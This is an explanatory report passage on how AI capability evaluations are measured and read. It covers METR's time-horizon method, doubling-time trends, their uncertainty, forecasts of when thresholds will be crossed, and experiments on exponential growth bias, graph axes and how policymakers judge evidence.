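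Help during the test can raise a score too. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. In hacking, this kind of feedback may be realistic, since an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. A novice trying to grow a virus can't check each answer this way, and may find out only weeks later that something went wrong. An expert tester may also write better prompts and spot more mistakes than that novice. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends matching the effort in a test to what the relevant attackers could realistically do.

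Artificial tasks can also make scores too high, because they leave out real obstacles such as a security team or the difficulty of obtaining restricted materials. On AISI's first two ranges, the lack of defenders helped the models, while the token limit held them back. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out.

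## Can a trend in results show when a threshold will be crossed?

Safeguards take time to build, so developers and governments want to know in advance when a model will reach a threshold. They might be able to predict this by comparing models released over several years, if the results follow a steady trend, but not by testing one model. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and many forecasts of AI progress rely on that growth.

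### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from about a second to about 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one that takes eight hours is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

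METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later set, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

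The model then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher a, and b is how much harder the model finds a task each time the length doubles. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is ln(1), or zero, which gives

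50% time horizon = 2^(a ÷ b)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a b of about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon has these predicted success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The model can therefore complete some tasks much longer than its horizon and fail at some much shorter ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

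### The latest trends

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and growth has since been faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026 and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at the earlier rate. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks. On the old set, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

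The new tasks behind that figure have answers that can be checked, and models did worse when METR tested their judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct solutions, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. The trend may therefore be steepest for work that is easiest to train on.

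In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. An eightfold increase would take 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both came out well above the new trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Leaving out any one model had moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check could not have predicted the results of the next two models.

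Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the measure used. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, show a break in the trend, while two capability indexes, the ECI and the MCI, don't. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output.

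### What a horizon doesn't mean

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, listed common misreadings. One is to treat a horizon as how long a model can work alone. A horizon measures how long tasks take people, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. A long run also isn't necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

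A model is not reliable enough to be handed every task shorter than its horizon. A 50% success rate is too low for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, and Kwa thinks some tasks need at least 98%. On the curve in the table, the two-hour model would reach 98% only on tasks of about 80 seconds. That number is only illustrative, because nobody can measure horizons at such high success rates yet. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon.

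For dangerous abilities, the 50% horizon can also be too short. An attacker who can try ten times may be satisfied with a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the same curve predicts that rate for tasks of about 25 hours.

Kwa points out that doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the amount of work that people can automate. Even if the model needs help half as often, its remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix. But people tend to assume that usefulness doubles with the horizon. For example, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" about every seven months.

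Researchers have to watch people use a model to find out how much time it saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and compared two models rather than work with and without AI, but it measured time saved directly.

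Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to guide someone through growing a virus.

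### How uncertain the numbers are

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. That is about a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or two years if it doubles every seven. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With that much uncertainty, it would make little sense to worry about whether the next model scored 10% or 20% higher.

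The interval is wide mainly because the test has few long tasks and strong models solve many of them. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes the same problem with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its estimated horizon is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could measure how much further its ability extended.

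METR also calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, objects that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its own professional network, and that it paid them by the hour. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most participants would have earned more by going slowly. On problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "five-hour task" may therefore take a newcomer five hours and someone who knows the project less than one.

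ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much some of these problems matter. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task someone gave up on probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. If METR had systematically chosen people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

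### Why doubling times are more reliable

In the same reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. One reason is that scaling all the task times equally doesn't affect it. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the ratios between horizons stay the same, so the line on the graph moves down without changing its slope.

Witkin replies that the errors may not be the same at every length. Very short tasks take almost anyone about the same time, while specialists might do long ones much faster than METR's participants did. Suppose the time estimates for one-minute tasks are right, but the tasks estimated at eight hours really take two. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings, but going from one minute to two hours takes only 6.9. A doubling time estimated at seven months would then really be nine months.

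METR could also have erred in the other direction. If it gave harder tasks to stronger people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks and overestimated the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Kwa accepts that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. These objections make the exact rate uncertain, but only a much larger error would turn a doubling every few months into slow growth.

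Witkin also notes that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which are closer to real work because they involve, for instance, limited resources or a changing environment. Kwa and colleagues reported this result too, but they also found that models, though less successful on messy tasks than on tidy ones, were improving at about the same rate on both, with no sign of a plateau.

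Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness in the trend. They estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. Outside that range, the usual assumption was fairly accurate. But their data include no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relationship must continue beyond that.

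### How well forecasts have done

Some prominent forecasters have recently revised their forecasts towards faster progress. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone who wrote the group's November forecast now thinks it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It is too early to score either forecast.

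Time horizons are easier to check, and extending METR's original trend would have given a forecast that was too low. Kwa and colleagues reported a horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives about six hours by November 2026, but METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours, on harder tasks.

Cotra tried to allow for faster growth. In January 2026, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her first forecast and well below her second. But METR used different tasks for this measurement, so the result doesn't establish which forecast was better.

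People have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisits arguments for very fast progress that year, which he had found fairly compelling. Progress that fast might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so progress had sped up, but by less than those arguments suggested.

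This record is a good reason to take fast trends seriously, but most of these forecasts were about horizons. An accurate horizon forecast doesn't show when a model will gain a particular dangerous capability.

### Company work and benchmark tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that the trend is misleading even about ordinary work. He compares benchmark horizons, which he estimated from models' ECI scores, with data from OpenAI and Google about tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

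Starting from METR's own measurement makes the gap smaller. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, the comparable 80% figure is between five and six hours, about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Part of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is counted. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need. If OpenAI counts the hours needed by staff who know the project, METR's finding about its own code suggests that a job that takes those staff 12 minutes could take an outsider between one and three and a half hours.

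Some company tasks may also be impossible for any model. Naam answers this objection in an addendum. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length fail because the request is unclear or a file is missing. A model then has to succeed at 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall, which, on the curve used earlier, cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

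The apparent pace of progress depends on the success rate used as well as on the tasks, and the internal results look better at lower success rates. In the November 2026 post from which Naam took his data, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This would put the 50% horizon at very roughly two or three hours. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

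Naam has a strong case that 27 hours on METR's tasks doesn't mean 27 hours of work at a company. His case that capability is growing slowly is weaker. Which measure is the better guide to dangerous capabilities also depends on the threat. METR's tasks give quick, clear feedback, so they are more like hacking than like growing a virus.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose the horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months. The time until it reaches T hours is

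months to wait = d × log₂(T ÷ H)

Kwa and colleagues used a trend of this kind to predict that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The table starts from METR's 27 hours instead and shows the wait for a working month and for a working year of 2,000 hours under four assumptions.

| Assumed growth | Months until 167 hours | Months until 2,000 hours |
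|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 9 | 17 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% more | 10 | 29 |

The last three rows give nearly the same date for the first target but dates that differ by a year for the second, and past data can hardly distinguish between them. Kwa gives a more extreme example from the AI Futures Project's model, where one assumption about how the difficulty changes with each doubling could move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

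Lifland and colleagues based their new 2027 forecast mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking the estimate.

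A more basic problem is that T is usually unknown for a capability threshold. OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold for hacking, for example, contains no number of hours. An analyst could time experts on an operation like those it describes and use the result as T. With a current horizon of 10 hours, a doubling time of 4.7 months and an operation that takes 200 expert hours, the threshold is about 20 months away. If the operation could take anywhere from 50 to 800 hours, the estimate ranges from 11 to 30 months. Measuring the trend more precisely would do little to narrow the date, because AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for the doubling time only changes the 200-hour estimate to between 18 and 22 months.

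Even the 200 hours may be the wrong figure. Cotra argues that very long projects are often collections of shorter ones. If ten experts could each do 20 hours of the operation separately, several copies of a model might do the same. A model would then need a horizon of about 20 hours, plus the ability to coordinate the work, and the wait would be under five months. She doubts that dividing up work will always succeed, since people benefit from understanding the whole project, but she expects it to work for many software projects.

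In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any available scale tracks capability closely enough to support claims about its size or speed, for the reasons about interval scales given earlier. Predicting a crossing date doesn't require equal steps, however. It would be enough to know that models cross the threshold at a horizon of about 200 hours, even if the last doubling was far harder than the first. But that requires evidence connecting horizons to the dangerous ability, which a longer or smoother trend can't provide. The connection may also be weak, since two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in how well they evade a security team or teach a novice a laboratory technique. AISI states that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

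One of Anthropic's thresholds can be measured on a scale, since it concerns whether AI progress has doubled in speed. METR's estimate for October 2026 was about double the old speed. But Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so the estimate couldn't establish whether progress had already passed the threshold.

A trend is more useful for deciding how soon to test again. If horizons double every eight months, a model tested six months from now might have a horizon 1.7 times as long as today's best. If they double every 3.6 months, it might be more than three times as long. A developer that kept the same testing schedule would then need a much larger safety margin.

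## How do people misread proportional and accelerating progress?

METR puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the doubling time is constant, the horizon was about 2.7 hours a year ago and will be about 270 hours a year from now. Someone who adds last year's gain of 24 hours to today's figure would expect only 51 hours. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias, the tendency to picture accelerating growth as a straight line.

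### The early experiments

Researchers usually trace the finding to an experiment that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, which followed soon after, gives the example of a pollution index that stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is about 22,000, which many people find hard to believe.

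In the 1975 experiment, people extended such series as if they grew by a constant factor, but they used far too small a factor. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write this model as

prediction = α × starting value × (true growth factor)^(β × time)

An unbiased person has an α and a β of 1. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, α was 1 or a little more in the early experiments, but β was typically below 0.2. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, someone who starts from the 1975 pollution index of 148 would predict only about 400 for 1980. Showing people a longer series doesn't improve their predictions, as the paper's title indicates.

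People did much better when the same process appeared as a falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the best prediction for 1980 is 3. Some measures of AI progress, such as the cost of a successful attack, also fall as models improve. Readers might judge these trends more accurately than the trend of a rising score.

Hamann (2022) considers the 1975 experiment flawed but its conclusion correct, as the title *On getting it right by being wrong* implies. The case for the bias therefore rests mainly on newer experiments.

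### Guessing the number of coronavirus cases

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 online study in which Americans guessed the country's total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%.

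In a second experiment, some participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and explaining that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than those of people who had not read the warning, and they supported social distancing more.

In a third experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half first estimated the number at four points in between, three days apart. Their final predictions were on average 173% higher than the other group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. The evidence was weaker for the difference in support (p = 0.024) than for the difference in predictions (p < 0.0001).

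Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated the third experiment with 124 German political science students in November 2020. They expected a smaller bias because the students had recently taken mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. The students read that American infections had gone from about 25,000 to about 50,000 in three days and estimated the number 15 days later. If infections kept doubling at that rate, the number would be 1.6 million. Students told to double the number every three days, and given space to note the intermediate results, gave estimates 142% higher than the rest.

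The students who got this help were also more supportive of limits on social contact. But their views on closing restaurants and wearing masks hardly differed from the other students', so a better grasp of growth doesn't increase support for every measure to slow it.

Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10 to 15% of the online participants in the original data had not read the questions properly or had answered at random, because many gave unrealistically high numbers from the first step. Such answers push the average up instead of cancelling out. They probably don't explain the whole effect, though, since the students showed a similar effect without this pattern.

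### Doubling times and growth rates

How a report describes growth can matter as much as any warning. Schonger and Sele told 227 Swiss university students, none of them in science or mathematics, that 974 people in a country had an infectious disease, and asked them to predict the number after 30 days by intuition, without a calculator. About half saw daily growth rates, and the others saw the equivalent doubling times.

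| Question | Correct answer | Median answer with growth rate | Median answer with doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases with fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by changing from fast growth to slow | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

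Growth is easier to calculate mentally from a doubling time than from a daily percentage. At one doubling every three days, 30 days contain ten doublings, which many people can work out in their heads, while hardly anyone can compound 26% thirty times. Someone who adds 26% of the original 974 cases each day for 30 days gets about 8,600, which is much closer to the students' median of 15,000 than to the correct answer of a million.

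METR and AISI already report doubling times, which is probably better than reporting monthly growth. A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same as growth of about 21% a month, but a reader who adds up the monthly figure 12 times instead of compounding it would expect horizons to grow 3.5-fold in a year rather than tenfold.

The students were aware of the bias but still showed it. At the end, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought, correctly, that most other participants had answered the fast-growth question too low, but most of the students had done so themselves. In another experiment, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants had a financial incentive to answer well and still strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

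The third question in the table produced the largest errors. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier report on the same experiment, gives results for students who saw this question first. About 66% of those shown growth rates and 76% of those shown doubling times undervalued the slowdown even by their own estimates, giving an answer smaller than the difference between their predictions for fast and slow growth.

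The same error could affect debates about slowing AI development. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 100-fold in two years, compared with about 11-fold if the doubling time lengthens to seven months. Someone who pictures both as gradual growth will see little benefit in the slowdown.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Exponential growth looks like a steepening curve on a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts. It looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Graphs of AI time horizons often use a logarithmic axis.

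In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students fictional daily coronavirus case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. In the data, Spain and the Czech Republic both had large outbreaks, but the Czech one started later. Each student saw only one type of axis.

| Question | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
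|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Students read the graph less accurately when its axis was logarithmic, though they could better see where it was going. On day 6, Spain's line was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. The right answer was 300, but many students chose 500 because they treated the axis as linear.

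The students also predicted the number of Czech cases on day 10, which was actually 640. With the linear axis, language students predicted 282 on average and computer science students 414. With the logarithmic axis, both groups overestimated. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues attribute both errors to the same habit of thinking in straight lines. The early part of a curve looks almost flat on a linear axis, and people extend the flat part. On a logarithmic axis, they can extend the line well enough but then read too high a number off the unfamiliar scale.

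The computer science students were more confident than the language students but no more accurate. After two slides of explanation, the computer science students' average prediction with the linear axis rose to 615 and the language students' to 406. There was no comparison group without the slides, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions a second time.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) also found that people predict better with logarithmic axes. The researchers explained both kinds of axis to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated most when the axis was linear and ran to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, which squashed the curve against the bottom. A graph needs such a long axis to also fit a more advanced outbreak.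 A linear graph of AI progress could have the same problem if it showed a short but fast-growing horizon, such as the one for using a computer by sight, next to the much longer one for software.

An experiment with about 2,000 Americans seems to contradict this. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed participants graphs of actual American COVID-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020. About 84% of those who saw a linear axis could tell in which of two weeks deaths had increased more, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one. For an imaginary infection, about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group could tell. The linear group also made better predictions. 41% of them fell in the range the researchers considered accurate, compared with 30% in the logarithmic group.

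But both groups tended to predict too many deaths. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) quotes the average predictions for a week later as 63,429 with the linear axis and 71,250 with the logarithmic one. The actual number was 54,256. Growth was already slowing, as the flattening logarithmic curve showed, so a display that led people to predict more growth made them less accurate. In the other experiments, where growth was steady, such a display could make them more accurate.

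The evidence on opinions is less consistent. Romano and colleagues found that the linear group worried somewhat more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but supported closing them less. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* reports that logarithmic graphs made people see the virus as less dangerous and reduced their support for policies against it. A Canadian experiment that Romano and colleagues cite found no effect.

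### The miles-per-gallon illusion

A single test score has no growth rate, so exponential growth bias can't explain how people misread it. Research on fuel economy is more relevant. American car buyers compare cars by miles per gallon, and in 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll described how people wrongly assume that equal gains in miles per gallon save equal amounts of fuel. Fuel used is distance divided by miles per gallon, so the same gain saves much more on an inefficient car. Over 10,000 miles, going from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves about 119 gallons, while going from 28 to 40 saves about 107.

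Larrick and Soll asked 77 students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel they would save. About 60% ranked them by the simple difference in miles per gallon, and only 1% got the order right. In another experiment, 171 adults chose which half of a town's fleet to replace. One option improved 100 cars from 15 to 19 miles per gallon, and the other improved 100 cars from 34 to 44. The first saves about twice as much fuel, but only 25% of those shown only miles per gallon chose it. When people also saw gallons per 100 miles, 64% did. According to Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency*, American fuel labels have since added this kind of figure, but they show it less prominently than miles per gallon.

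Success rates can mislead in the same way. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average to succeed once, where p is the model's success rate. A rise from 5% to 10% cuts the average from 20 attempts to 10, but a rise from 50% to 55% cuts it only from 2 to about 1.8. At $10 an attempt, the first rise saves the attacker $100 per success and the second saves less than $2, though both are gains of five percentage points.

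With a long chain of steps, such as the 32-step attack discussed earlier, the gains near the top matter most instead. Someone who treats equal gains as equal progress can therefore overestimate or underestimate the importance of a particular gain.

Fuel economy is the easier case because a simple formula converts miles per gallon into fuel used. Nobody has a formula that converts "40% of expert performance" into danger, so a tester can't fix the problem by changing units.

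### Percentages without a clear reference class

A percentage is also ambiguous when its reference class (the set of things it refers to) isn't stated. Weather forecasts are the classic example. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that it rains on three out of ten days with such conditions. When Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast meant, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. They had filled in the missing reference class with whatever seemed natural.

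Readers can misread "40% of expert performance" in the same way. A developer might mean 40% of the experts' average score, but readers might think the model can do 40% of an expert's job or that it beats 40% of experts.

A clearer label may not be enough. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people saw a score for the quality of an AI system's explanations and decided whether to rely on its answers about images. The scores affected how much people relied on the AI, but renaming them, for example to a generic "AI confidence", made little difference. If people read capability results the same way, many will remember the 40% but not what it measured.

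### Experiments with AI results

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people the same AI capability result in different formats and compares what they conclude. By contrast, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) found 11 experimental studies of how people judge the growth of infectious diseases.

*AILuminate* (2025), an AI safety benchmark, lists the risk that users will misunderstand how it displays scores, and its remedy is to test the design on the intended users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) starts with a plain-language "AI Nutrition Label" for each model and offers more detailed views to readers who want them. Its design principles draw on psychology, but that isn't evidence that readers interpret the label correctly.

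The closest experiments don't test how people interpret partial progress toward a threshold. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) asks 140 Americans to rate displays of information about facial recognition, but not to interpret a model's score. In that study, 53% found the new display comprehensive, compared with 32% for the old one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks people how effective they think AI safety testing is, but it varies how texts describe AI systems, not how they present test results.

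In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive affected 2,440 American adults. ScienceBlog reports that some read 2026, others 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. People who read early dates expected automation a little sooner but were hardly more likely to want new policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* quotes the researchers as calling these beliefs "stubborn". In the coronavirus experiments, by contrast, correcting people's expectations changed some of their views on policy. The coronavirus was already in the news every day, and AI forecasts might not change policy views until the danger is similarly visible.

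The growth experiments apply most directly to trends such as time horizons, and only while those trends are exponential. They don't apply to percentage scores over a long period, because a score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%. Expecting growth to slow isn't always a bias, since many real processes grow exponentially for a while and then level off.

People who know about exponential growth can also overcorrect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that humanity may be failing to understand the exponential growth of AI. It then takes a seven-month doubling time for task length to mean that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year", and extrapolates to systems roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The paper cautions that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. Even if it does, a model that can complete tasks three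 times as long isn't necessarily three times as capable, or three times as close to a threshold.

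## Do policymakers read such results more accurately?

In experiments on related tasks, officials and elected politicians have usually made the same mistakes as other people, even though judging evidence is part of their work. Most of these experiments used figures about schools, aid and public health. None used an AI result, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials would read a partial score.

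### How large an effect is

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Most were senior, and all worked with evidence about government programmes. They read descriptions of several invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. The descriptions stated how many people a programme would reach, how long its effects would last, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step toward it. Together, these three factors determine the programme's total impact, which varied up to a thousandfold between versions of the same programme.

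Toma and Bell measured how closely the officials' valuations followed impact with an elasticity, e:

ratio of values = (ratio of impacts)^e

Someone who values programmes in proportion to their impact has an e of 1. The officials' e was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as much. Among 500 members of the public, e was 0.21, so the same increase in impact raised their valuation about fourfold. Chance could explain the difference between the groups (p = 0.147), although the World Bank blog post *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* describes the public as "markedly less sensitive".

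Seeing two versions of a programme side by side helped both groups, as did a calculator that converted each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped. The table shows what the elasticities imply for a programme with 1,000 times the impact.

| How people saw the programmes | Increase in value, officials | Increase in value, public |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10 times | 4 times |
| Side by side | 60 times | 25 times |
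| With the calculator | 38 times | 14 times |
| Side by side with the calculator | Not tested | 65 times |

A low elasticity can be reasonable, since an official might see some value in launching any programme or doubt that a very large one would work. But the calculator used only facts already on the page, so its effect suggests that many officials had trouble combining them. Neither aid improved the judgments officials later made without it. In the side-by-side display, officials easily saw which version was stronger but were worse at judging how much stronger, since they distinguished less well between the three weaker levels of impact.

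Officials also differed greatly in how sensitive they were to impact. The most sensitive quarter valued programmes almost in proportion to their impact, while the least sensitive quarter gave nearly the same value to programmes whose impact differed a thousandfold. Officials were more sensitive when they judged programmes in their own policy area. If this also holds for AI, an official who works on cybersecurity may read a hacking score much better than a colleague who has never seen one.

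### How certain a result is

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers from national governments, and the others were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated the likelihood of various effects of a school programme on enrolment, saw two invented study results, and then estimated again. The results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and had wide confidence intervals, narrow ones or none.

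Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the intervals, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after seeing six studies, a typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased person with the same initial beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too certain, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

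These biases did not differ significantly between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, or between these groups and people recruited online. But the policymakers started with higher expectations and more certainty than the researchers, even though they knew less about the programmes.

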